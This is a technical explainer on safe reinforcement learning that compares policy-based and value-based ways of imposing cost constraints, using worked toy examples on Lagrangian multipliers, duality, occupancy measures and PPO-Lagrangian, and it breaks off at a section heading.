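# Policy-based and value-based safe reinforcement learning: how each imposes safety constraints and where each fails

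## What are safety constraints, and how do policy-based and value-based methods differ?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, where reward is a number it receives after each action. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some measure of harm within a limit. For example, a delivery robot should be quick without running into people. Most researchers in the field write this requirement as a constraint on an optimisation problem, which they solve with descendants of two older families of algorithm. Policy-based methods adjust the agent's behaviour directly, while value-based methods learn to estimate how good each action is and use those estimates to choose actions.

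### Policies and values

Policy-based and value-based methods both model the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward $r$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

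Suppose a warehouse robot at a loading dock has to deliver a parcel to the correct shelf. It can take a one-step shortcut over a wet floor or a dry two-step detour through a side aisle. Delivery earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode (one complete run of the task), and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

Three functions measure how well a policy does, and Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define them in the usual way:

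$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big], \quad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s, a_0 = a\Big], \quad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

$V$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from a state if it follows $\pi$. $Q$ is the same total when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage $A = Q - V$ measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. For the robot, $Q(\text{dock}, \text{shortcut})$ is 10, and $Q(\text{dock}, \text{detour})$ is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, because the reward comes one step later. If the robot tosses a fair coin to choose a route, $V(\text{dock})$ is 9.5, so the shortcut's advantage is +0.5 and the detour's is −0.5.

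The sum for the detour is a small case of the Bellman equation, which ties the value of an action to the value of the state it leads to:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$$

Value-based methods replace $V^\pi(s')$ in this equation with $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, so that $Q$ becomes the value of the best possible behaviour instead of the current one. They train by adjusting the estimate of $Q$ until the two sides of the equation agree. The agent then takes the action with the highest $Q$.

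### Adding a cost

Nothing in the reward so far reflects the wet floor. Suppose that on one shortcut in five the robot skids and scrapes a rack, though it still delivers the parcel. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) records this with a second signal, the cost $c$, here 1 for each scrape and 0 otherwise. The cost stays separate from the reward and has its own limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d, \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

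$J_R$ is the expected total reward from the start of the episode, and $J_C$ is the expected total cost. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit. Costs also have their own versions of $V$, $Q$ and $A$. In the warehouse, $Q_C(\text{dock}, \text{shortcut})$ is 0.2 and $Q_C(\text{dock}, \text{detour})$ is 0. A learned estimate of one of these cost functions is called a cost critic.

If the limit is $d = 0.1$ and the robot takes the shortcut with probability $p$, then $J_R = 9 + p$ and $J_C = 0.2p$. Without the constraint, the robot would always take the shortcut. With it, $p$ can be at most 0.5, so the best policy takes the shortcut half the time, which gives $J_R = 9.5$ and $J_C = 0.1$, exactly the limit.

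According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026), Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs established that a finite CMDP has an optimal policy that stays the same over time but may have to choose actions at random. The survey mentions this randomising for problems with several constraints, but the warehouse example shows that one constraint is enough to require it.

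### What kind of limit?

The constraint above is a cumulative constraint, which limits expected cost summed over an episode. A policy can satisfy it and still have some episodes with very high costs. For example, another robot might be limited to an average of one collision per episode and have 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 and 5 collisions over ten typical episodes (undiscounted, for simplicity). The average is 0.9, so its policy satisfies the constraint even though two of the ten episodes have far more than one collision.

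A chance constraint, also called a probabilistic constraint, caps how often the total may exceed the limit, for example in at most 10% of episodes. This robot exceeds it in 20%, so it violates the constraint. An almost-sure constraint requires the total to stay within the limit with probability 1, and the robot violates that too. A state-wise constraint, such as "no collision at any step", must hold at every step or in every state visited, and the robot breaks it nine times. The last column of the table adds a robot that collides exactly once in every episode, which satisfies the almost-sure constraint but violates the state-wise one.

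| Constraint | Condition | Costs 0 (eight times), 4, 5 | Cost 1 in every episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | average total ≤ 1 | met (0.9) | met (1.0) |
| Chance | total > 1 in at most 10% of episodes | broken (20%) | met (0%) |
| Almost-sure, on the total | total ≤ 1 with probability 1 | broken | met |
| State-wise | cost 0 at every step | broken | broken |

Whether a cumulative or state-wise constraint is appropriate depends on the harm. Liu, Halev and Liu (2021), in *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, give a robot's total energy use as a typical cumulative constraint and accident avoidance as a typical state-wise one, which they call "instantaneous". With a limit on total energy, lower use on one day can offset higher use on another. Kushwaha and colleagues point to the torque limits of a robot arm, where exceeding a limit even once can irreversibly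 damage the hardware. A constraint on average torque would not prevent that damage.

In Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, there are seven such formulations, and the useful part of the work is the proofs of how they relate. One of these turns an almost-sure limit on the total into a rule for each step. Keep a running remaining budget, the cost limit minus the cost so far. Since costs are never negative, the total stays within the limit exactly when no step costs more than what remains. With a limit of 1, a robot that has collided once has a budget of 0 and cannot afford another collision. Under discounting, the leftover budget grows at each step, because later costs count for less:

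$$\eta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t - c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad \eta_0 = d$$

Wachi and colleagues extend the same trick to the ordinary cumulative constraint by taking expectations on both sides. That is correct, but I would not rely on it too heavily in practice, because the threshold becomes the average budget over all the episodes the policy might produce, and a robot in the middle of one episode cannot calculate that from its own history.

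A different inequality links the cumulative and chance constraints. The probability of at least one collision never exceeds the expected number of collisions, so a designer who wants collisions in at most 10% of episodes can ensure this with a cumulative limit of 0.1. That limit can be stricter than necessary, sometimes much stricter. For the robot with two bad days, the true probability is 0.2 but the expected number is 0.9, because all its collisions happen on those two days.

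There is also the matter of when the constraint has to hold. Wachi and colleagues find that algorithms for limits on a total usually aim at a policy that is safe once training has converged, while those that guarantee safety during training typically work with per-step limits. Liu, Halev and Liu explain why safety during training is hard for an agent without prior knowledge of its environment: it learns by trying things, and some of what it tries will break the constraint. (Training on a fixed set of old data avoids this particular problem, since the agent tries nothing.)

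### The Lagrangian

The most common way to handle a cumulative constraint is to fold it into the objective:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

This is the Lagrangian, and $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. The bracket is positive when the policy exceeds the cost limit, and $\lambda$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of excess cost. Kushwaha and colleagues call it the "price" of violating the constraint. For a fixed $\lambda$, the problem is an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda c$ at each step.

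In the warehouse, the shortcut earns 1 more point of reward than the detour but adds 0.2 expected scrapes, so the two routes tie when the penalty per scrape, $\lambda$, is 5 points. At $\lambda = 3$ the robot always takes the shortcut and exceeds the limit, while at $\lambda = 8$ it always takes the detour. At $\lambda = 5$ the coin toss is one of many policies that score equally well, so scalarisation, which fixes the weight in advance, does not single it out. Most methods therefore adjust $\lambda$ during training, raising it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it while the policy is below the limit.

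### Where the constraint acts

Both policy-based and value-based methods can use a Lagrangian, so a better way to tell them apart is by whether the constraint acts on the policy update (policy-based) or on the choice of action (value-based).

A policy-based method represents $\pi$ explicitly, usually as a neural network with parameters $\theta$, and adjusts $\theta$ in small steps in the direction that raises the objective. For the warehouse robot, $p$ could be the parameter. Training raises $p$ to increase reward, and the method penalises or shortens any update that would push $p$ above 0.5. After training, the robot draws a route from the finished policy, and nothing checks the route it draws.

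A value-based method learns $Q$ and $Q_C$ for each route and, because it has no separate policy to adjust, imposes the constraint when it compares the routes. One simple rule is to discard every action whose $Q_C$ exceeds the remaining budget and take the action with the highest $Q$ among the rest. With a budget of 0.1, the robot discards the shortcut every time and earns 9, half a point less than the coin toss. If it estimates the shortcut's $Q_C$ as 0.05 when the true value is 0.2, it takes the shortcut every time.

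The choice of action can also happen during training, because the value-based form of the Bellman equation takes a maximum over next actions. Gu and colleagues describe a constrained Q-learning system for highway driving decisions, by Kalweit and colleagues, that restricts the set of actions during the update of $Q$. By the test above, this is still a value-based constraint.

Four standard algorithms illustrate the two families, though none was built for safety. REINFORCE and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) are policy-based. REINFORCE runs whole episodes and raises the probability of actions that were followed by high total reward, while PPO maximises a deliberately conservative estimate of how much an update will improve the policy. DQN (deep Q-network) is value-based. It trains a neural network to estimate $Q$ and takes the action with the highest output. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns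 both a stochastic policy, the actor, and a $Q$-function, the critic, and uses the critic to train the actor.

These algorithms also differ in the data they can learn from. The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes on-policy methods, which use only data from the current policy, from off-policy methods, which can also use data gathered by other policies. REINFORCE and PPO are on-policy, while DQN and SAC are off-policy. According to *Part 2*, a chapter of OpenAI's 2018 teaching material on the kinds of RL algorithm, policy optimisation tends to be more stable because it directly improves what one cares about, while Q-learning needs much less data when it works. Needing less data also matters for safety on a physical robot, because each new episode risks a collision.

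SAC is hard to classify, and textbooks disagree about it. OpenAI places it between policy optimisation and Q-learning. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, lists it as policy-based. The tutorial *RL103* stresses how much it inherits from DQN, including the $Q$-network and the store of past experience it learns from.

In the literature on safe methods, the number of methods in each family also depends heavily on whether actor-critic is a separate category. Gu and colleagues name six works as policy-based safe RL, among them constrained policy optimisation (CPO), and eight as value-based. They use the same two labels when comparing how much data or computation algorithms need to reach a near-optimal policy, with ten value-based entries and five policy-based ones. One of those value-based entries, OPDOP, has "proximal policy optimization" in its full name. Their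 table of convergence results instead uses three labels, with nine actor-critic entries, five policy gradient and only two value-based.

Actor-critic methods are both policy-based and value-based, so it seems better to classify them by how they use the cost estimate than to force them into one category. The constraint acts on the policy update if a cost critic only shapes the gradient that trains the actor, and on action selection if the critic rejects actions that the actor proposes while the agent is running. Reward constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), which Gu and colleagues classify as actor-critic, includes cost in the reward during training, so its constraint acts on the policy update even though it also learns a value function.

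## Why can a constrained agent not simply take the action with the best value?

In an ordinary MDP, an agent with accurate values can take the action with the highest $Q$ in each state, and the resulting deterministic policy is optimal wherever the episode starts. Under a cumulative constraint, the best policy may have to choose between actions at random, as the warehouse robot did. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action cannot follow such a policy.

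### A two-state example

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. It has two states, left (L) and right (R), and a discount factor of 0, so only the first step counts. The original sets a minimum on a second reward, which the version below converts into a non-negative cost.

| State and action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| L, stay | 0 | 0.5 |
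| L, move to R | 1 | 1 |
| R, stay (the only action) | 1 | 0 |

The agent starts in L with probability 0.75 and in R otherwise, and the cost limit is 0.5. If $q$ is the probability of staying when in L, then

$$J_R = 0.75(1-q) + 0.25 = 1 - 0.75q, \qquad J_C = 0.75\big(0.5q + (1-q)\big) = 0.75 - 0.375q$$

The policy is within the limit when $q$ is at least 2/3. Reward falls as $q$ rises, so the best policy stays with probability 2/3 and earns 0.5. Neither of the two deterministic policies can match this within the limit. Always staying earns 0.25, and always moving earns 1 but has a cost of 0.75, which is over the limit.

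An agent that is greedy on $Q$ always moves, while one that first discards every action whose $Q_C$ exceeds the budget of 0.5 always stays and gets half the reward it could have had. The loss is much larger with a limit of 0.74, where the best randomised policy earns 0.98 and the best deterministic one still earns 0.25. Szepesvári notes that the loss from ruling out randomisation can be as large as the difference between the best policy and the worst.

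### The scalarisation fallacy

The natural fix is to subtract a weighted cost from the value and take the action with the highest $Q - \lambda Q_C$. In L, staying then scores $-0.5\lambda$ and moving scores $1 - \lambda$, which are equal at $\lambda = 2$. The agent always moves if $\lambda$ is smaller than 2 and always stays if it is larger, and both policies are bad.

Setting $\lambda$ to exactly 2 does not help either, because every value of $q$ then scores the same, just as every mix of routes did for the warehouse robot at $\lambda = 5$. Breaking the tie with a fair coin gives a cost of 0.5625, which is over the limit. In practice, there would be no tie, because a small error in the learned values would make one action or the other score higher.

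Szepesvári uses the term "scalarisation fallacy" for the belief that, with the right multiplier, you can merge reward and cost into a single reward and solve an ordinary MDP. He points out that every ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, so a solver can return a deterministic policy for the merged problem. That answer is wrong if every deterministic policy is suboptimal in the CMDP. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, and stress that it applies even to the optimal multiplier.

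Szepesvári's analogy is rock-paper-scissors, which has the same structure. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even on average whatever she does. But if she always plays rock, Bob can gain by switching to paper. He has nothing to gain by switching only if she also plays each move a third of the time. In the CMDP, the multiplier corresponds to Bob. Always moving is a best response to $\lambda = 2$, but it exceeds the limit, so raising $\lambda$ would lower its score.

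What if $\lambda$ keeps adjusting? Suppose that after each round of training the multiplier changes by 0.4 times the excess cost, $J_C - 0.5$, and that it starts at 1.98:

| Round | $\lambda$ | Greedy action in L | Reward | Cost | Next $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | move | 1 | 0.75 | 2.08 |
| 2 | 2.08 | stay | 0.25 | 0.375 | 2.03 |
| 3 | 2.03 | stay | 0.25 | 0.375 | 1.98 |

Round 4 is the same as round 1, so the cycle repeats forever. Over the three rounds, the reward and the cost both average 0.5, which is the constrained optimum, but no single round has the right policy. For example, stopping training after round 1 leaves an agent that always moves. A smaller step keeps $\lambda$ closer to 2, but the policy still flips.

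In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) found the same behaviour in a task where the future does matter. Their agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a location between them. From this middle location it can move to either region, and from a region it can return to the middle or stay. Choosing between the two available actions with a fair coin solves the task, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

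No fixed pair of weights on the two regions produces that policy. If both weights are below 1, the best response is to return to the middle at every opportunity. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the best response is to stay in that region permanently. If both equal 1, all policies score the same. In a simulation of 1,000 runs of ten steps each, with weights that adjusted between runs, the weight on the first region passed 1 at run 989, and the probability of staying there jumped from 0 to 1. Only the average over all the runs came to a third.

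### Zero duality gap

There is a well-known theorem that seems to contradict all this. For any $\lambda$, the best achievable value of the Lagrangian is at least as high as the best reward within the limit, because a policy within the limit loses nothing from the penalty term. In the two-state problem this upper bound is

$$D(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda) = \max\{\,1 - 0.25\lambda,\; 0.25 + 0.125\lambda\,\}$$

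where the first expression comes from always moving and the second from always staying. The lowest bound is 0.5, at $\lambda = 2$, and 0.5 is also the best reward within the limit. The difference between the lowest bound and the true optimum is the duality gap, and here it is zero.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero in every CMDP where rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare. The zero gap is also called strong duality, and the requirement on the policy is Slater's condition. In this example, always staying satisfies Slater's condition, with a cost of 0.375. The result is not obvious, because expected reward is not a concave function of the policy, and problems of that kind usually have a gap.

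Paternain and colleagues concluded that one can solve the constrained problem by solving its dual, which means finding the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest bound. Zero duality gap means that the two problems have the same optimal value, but the agent also needs a policy. Two years later, in the paper with the monitoring task, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (the same four researchers) showed that the policies that maximise the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier $\lambda^\star$ always include the constrained optima but can include many others. In the two-state problem they include every policy, so the theorem correctly gives the optimal reward as 0.5 but does not determine $q$.

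When there is a single probability to adjust, the right policy is easy to pick out of the set because its cost must equal the limit. In general, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue, finding it is as hard as solving the original problem. An ordinary learning algorithm also cannot search for it, because the algorithm receives only the merged reward $r - \lambda c$ and cannot distinguish a policy that costs 0.5 from one that costs 0.75. If only one policy maximises the Lagrangian at $\lambda^\star$, however, that policy must be the constrained optimum, and the fallacy does no harm.

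The theorem also requires a rich enough set of policies. Among deterministic policies, the best reward within the limit is 0.25, while the lowest bound is still 0.5, so the gap is 0.25. This affects value-based methods because a greedy agent can only follow deterministic policies. A neural network that outputs action probabilities does much better. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within $\epsilon$, the states and actions it visits differ from that policy's by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total, so the gap shrinks as the network improves.

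Uncertainty about the environment can bring back the duality gap even with randomised policies. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability is known only to lie in some range. The gap is positive in this example and falls to zero when the range shrinks to a single value.

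### Occupancy measures

The proof of zero duality gap uses a different description of a policy, one in which the constrained problem becomes easy. Instead of listing the probability of each action in each state, it lists how often the policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted:

$$\nu^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

This is the policy's occupancy measure. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries sum to 1. In the two-state problem, the best policy has an occupancy of 0.5 for staying in L, 0.25 for moving, and 0.25 for R.

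Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these numbers, so the CMDP turns into a linear program:

$$\max_{\nu \ge 0}\; \sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,d$$

$$\text{and}\quad \sum_a \nu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}\nu(s',a')\,P(s\,|\,s',a') \quad \text{for every } s$$

Here $\mu$ is the starting distribution. The last line requires the visits to a state to equal the episodes that start there plus the arrivals from elsewhere. If $x$ and $y$ are the occupancies of staying and moving in L, the two-state problem is to maximise $y + 0.25$ subject to $x + y = 0.75$ and $0.5x + y \le 0.5$. The solution is $x = 0.5$ and $y = 0.25$. Dividing each occupancy by the total for L recovers the policy, which stays with probability $0.5/0.75 = 2/3$.

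The linear program also shows why a constrained agent may need to act randomly. Without a cost limit, the possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. A linear objective always has a maximum at a corner, so ordinary MDPs never need randomness. The cost limit cuts through the solid and creates new corners partway along the old edges, where each point is a mixture of two deterministic policies. Changing $\lambda$ only tilts the objective over the uncut solid, so a greedy agent jumps from one old corner to another and never selects the mixtures between them.

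Szepesvári cites a result from Altman's book that a finite CMDP with $n$ constraints has an optimal policy that randomises in at most $n$ states. A robot with one cost limit and a million states may therefore need to randomise in only one of them, but it cannot work out from the values what probability to give each action there.

The duality gap is zero because we can mix occupancy measures freely. If we average the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different cost limits, the result is the occupancy measure of some policy, whose reward and cost are the averages of the original two. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the limit $d$. In the two-state problem, it is the straight line $2d - 0.5$ between limits of 0.375 and 0.75, and it is flat after that. The slope of the line is 2, which is $\lambda^\star$. With only deterministic policies, the line becomes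 a step from 0.25 up to 1, which produces the duality gap.

The linear program is simple, but solving it requires a variable for every state-action pair, as well as the transition probabilities. A robot that sees through a camera has far too many states to list, and a learning agent does not know the probabilities in advance.

### The right action depends on other episodes

The starting distribution $\mu$ appears in the linear program, and the optimal policy changes with it. If the agent starts in L with probability $\beta$, where $\beta$ is at least 0.5, the best probability of staying is $(2\beta - 1)/\beta$:

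| Probability of starting in L | Best probability of staying | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row's policy is wrong for every other row. If a company trains an agent on the third row and deploys it where every episode starts in L, the agent's expected cost rises from 0.5 to 0.67, even though neither the policy nor the environment's response to each action has changed. An ordinary MDP doesn't have this problem, because its greedy policy is optimal for every starting distribution.

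This also violates Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds that the remainder of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. The principle lets an algorithm work out values backwards from the end of an episode, and Q-learning relies on it. In the original problem, the best plan for an episode that starts in L with a limit of 0.5 is to stay every time. The best overall policy, however, moves a third of the time, for an expected cost of 0.67 from L. It meets the limit only because a quarter of episodes start in R and have zero cost, so what the agent should do in L depends on episodes that never reach L.

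McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, describes the same obstacle for planning algorithms. The value of a decision can depend on the costs of earlier decisions and of "concurrent" ones, which the agent would have made if the episode had gone differently, so a single backward pass cannot determine that value. Some value-based methods add the remaining budget to the state, which accounts for earlier costs in the same episode but not for the costs of concurrent decisions.

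### Why not settle for a deterministic policy?

Many designers would give up some reward to avoid choosing actions at random. McMahan gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Szepesvári mentions accountability, since a random decision is hard to justify to a customer. Controlled pseudorandom numbers make such a decision reproducible, but no easier to justify.

The best deterministic policy can be much harder to find than the best randomised one. Eugene Feinberg showed in 2000 that even checking whether a deterministic policy exists that meets the constraints is NP-hard when the policy can depend only on the current state. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that have no known fast method.

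The proof, which Szepesvári outlines, starts from a classic hard puzzle: given a map of one-way streets, is there a round trip that visits every junction exactly once? Turn each junction into a state and each street into an action, with a discount factor of 1/2. Charge one cost of 1 whenever the agent leaves the starting junction and a second cost of 1 on every other step. With four junctions, a full round trip leaves the start at steps 0, 4, 8 and so on, and its total for the first cost is

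$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2^4} + \tfrac{1}{2^8} + \dots = \tfrac{16}{15}$$

The two costs always total 2, so limits of 16/15 on the first and 14/15 on the second force the first to be exactly 16/15. Returning after three steps gives a first cost of 8/7, and never returning gives a second cost of 1, both of which are too high. Only a return after exactly four steps meets both limits. A deterministic policy that sees only the current junction cannot repeat a junction before it returns, because it would take the same street again and circle forever. A policy within both limits therefore exists exactly when the round trip does, so a fast way to check whether the CMDP has such a policy would also solve the puzzle quickly.

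Randomised policies avoid this difficulty because the linear program covers them. With a single cost, feasibility is also easy to check by finding the policy with the lowest expected cost and comparing that cost with the limit. But finding the best deterministic policy under a single limit is still hard, because it includes the knapsack problem of choosing which items to pack under a weight limit. Suppose an agent is equally likely to start in any of three states. Each state has a safe action with no reward or cost, and a risky action. The risky actions have rewards of 9, 10 and 10 and costs of 3, 4 and 5, and the costs of the chosen actions may add up to at most 8.

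A deterministic agent has to find the best combination of actions that fits within the cost limit, which is worth 19. With three states it can try every combination, but each further state doubles the number. A randomising agent ranks the actions by reward per unit of cost. It takes the first two, has 1 unit of the cost limit left, and takes the third with probability 1/5, earning 21 in total. It randomises in only one state, consistent with the result from Altman's book.

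### Ways around the problem

The most direct solution is to accept the randomness and mix policies. In the two-state problem, an agent can pick a policy at random before each episode, choosing "always stay" with probability 2/3 and "always move" with probability 1/3, which makes its expected reward and cost exactly optimal. The two can also be combined into one policy that randomises at each step, as long as each policy's action probabilities in a state are weighted by how often that policy visits the state. For example, suppose one policy spends 80% of its discounted time in a certain state and always goes left there, while another spends 20% there and always goes right. An equal mixture of the two should go left in that state 80% of the time, not 50%.

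Mixing policies is awkward with large neural networks. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the average has to be over policies, not their parameters, so the obvious implementation stores every network that training produced. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) likewise report that averaging the parameters of deep networks does not work, and they look instead for algorithms whose last policy converges. The discussion of adaptive multipliers covers these algorithms.

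Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prefer to keep updating the multiplier $\lambda$ after training. They train one policy that takes $\lambda$ as an extra input and learns the best response to every value of it. During deployment, the agent measures its own cost and uses it to update $\lambda$, which tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement. They prove that the long-run average then meets the requirements with probability 1, with a loss of reward proportional to the step size of the multiplier. In a test where the agent had to monitor four regions for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. The method suits an agent that runs for a long time and can measure its costs as it goes. It is less useful for an agent with a single short episode, because the guarantee is about the long run.

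For designers who need a deterministic policy, McMahan offers an approximation algorithm. It finds a policy that fully satisfies the cost limit and gives up at most $\epsilon$ of the reward that the best deterministic policy could earn, for any $\epsilon$ the designer chooses. The algorithm swaps the objective and the constraint, so that the agent minimises cost while earning at least a required amount of reward. The state includes the reward still required, and with each action the agent also sets a requirement for every possible next state. The algorithm rounds these requirements down to keep their number manageable, which can reduce the reward but can't cause the policy to exceed the cost limit.

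The algorithm needs a finite problem with known transition probabilities and either bounded rewards or, for a percentage guarantee, rewards that are never negative. The bound on its running time grows with the seventh power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 128. It handles one limit on expected cost or one almost-sure limit, but it can't handle several limits together or chance constraints. This is consistent with the street-map proof, which uses two limits and a policy without memory, because McMahan's policies face one limit and may depend on what has happened so far. The algorithm also can't beat the best deterministic policy, which achieves a value of 0.25 in the two-state problem, where 0.5 is possible.

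In continuous problems, a deterministic policy may do as well as a randomised one. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) builds on a result of Feinberg and Piunovskiy that requires the problem to be non-atomic, meaning that no single state has positive probability, either at the start or after any action. Physical systems with continuous random noise usually satisfy this, but problems with finitely many states never do. Under this assumption, deterministic policies can reach every combination of reward and cost that randomised ones can, and the duality gap is zero for them too.

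This is because the state can replace the coin. Suppose the agent in L also has a position $x$, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A policy that stays when $x$ is below 2/3 and moves otherwise is deterministic and still stays two thirds of the time. Acting greedily does not find this policy, though. If $x$ has no effect on reward or cost, then the two actions tie at every position when $\lambda = 2$, and the agent still switches actions at every position at once as $\lambda$ crosses 2. Rozada and colleagues warn that recovering the policy from $\lambda^\star$ can be difficult in continuous problems as well. Their own algorithm adds a small extra penalty to the Lagrangian, and their convergence proof assumes that the action values are concave.

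Greedy choice works if the reward depends on position. If moving earns $0.5 + x$ instead of 1, the agent at $\lambda = 7/3$ prefers to move exactly when $x$ is above 2/3. This policy has a cost of 0.5 and a reward of about 0.58, which is optimal. As $\lambda$ changes, the threshold shifts smoothly instead of jumping from one end to the other. The fallacy therefore matters when many visits are to states with tied actions, and a problem with varied, continuous rewards may have almost no such visits.

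Finally, some limits are so extreme that randomising gains nothing. Moskovitz and colleagues note that when a limit is close to the lowest or highest value a policy can reach, one signal dominates and an ordinary MDP gives nearly the right answer. In the two-state problem, a limit of 0.75 or more permits always moving, and a limit of 0.375 permits only always staying. A limit of zero is the most useful case. Since costs are never negative, a policy has an expected cost of zero only if it never takes an action that could lead to a cost. The agent can discard those actions and take the highest-valued one that remains. If the problem allows a cost of zero, no randomised policy within the limit earns more.

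## How do policy-gradient methods penalise violations with an adaptive multiplier?

A neural network that outputs action probabilities can represent the policy that stays in L two thirds of the time, which no greedy agent can follow. Most policy-based methods try to find and keep such a policy with two updates. One trains the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and the other adjusts $\lambda$. The policy and $\lambda$ often oscillate around the solution without converging.

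### The combined advantage

Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lower it for actions with a negative one. For reward, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J_R = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\, A_R(s,a)\big]$$

where the expectation is over the states and actions that the policy visits, with later visits discounted. The gradient of expected cost is the same with $A_C$ in place of $A_R$. The cost limit $d$ is a constant, so it vanishes from the gradient of the Lagrangian:

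$$\nabla_\theta L = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\big(A_R(s,a) - \lambda A_C(s,a)\big)\big]$$

While the warehouse robot still chooses the shortcut half the time, the shortcut has a reward advantage of 0.5. Its cost advantage is 0.1, because it causes 0.2 expected scrapes against an average of 0.1. At $\lambda = 3$ the combined advantage is 0.2, so training makes the shortcut more likely. At $\lambda = 8$ it is −0.3, so the shortcut becomes less likely. The cost limit affects the policy only through $\lambda$.

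### PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian puts the combined advantage into PPO. One round of training goes like this:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the reward and cost of every step.
2. Average the total cost per episode to estimate $J_C$.
3. Use a reward critic and a cost critic to estimate $A_R$ and $A_C$ for each action taken, and merge them into $A = (A_R - \lambda A_C)/(1+\lambda)$.
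4. Take several gradient steps on PPO's clipped objective, $\mathbb{E}[\min(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)A)]$, where $\rho$ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one.
5. Retrain both critics on the batch.
6. Set $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta_\lambda (J_C - d))$.

The clipping keeps each update small. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, making an action with a positive advantage more than 1.2 times as likely as before does not increase the objective further. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) divides by $1+\lambda$ because a large multiplier would otherwise cause steps big enough to destabilise learning.

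Suppose the cost limit is 25, $\lambda$ starts at 0.5, and its learning rate $\eta_\lambda$ is 0.02:

| Round | Measured cost | Excess over limit | New $\lambda$ | Weight on cost, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 35 | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 40 | 15 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 20 | −5 | 1.4 | 0.58 |

After round 3 the policy is under the limit, but the penalty is heavier than it was after round 1, when the cost was 60. If the cost stayed at 20, $\lambda$ would take two more rounds to return to 1.2.

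The starting value and learning rate of $\lambda$ matter a good deal. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the safe RL library OmniSafe, large values can leave the agent with little reward and small ones can leave it over the limit, so users often struggle to find a compromise. The page's text puts the $\lambda$ update after the policy update, as in the list above, but its code outline puts it before. The order affects the oscillations described below.

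### RCPO and separate time scales

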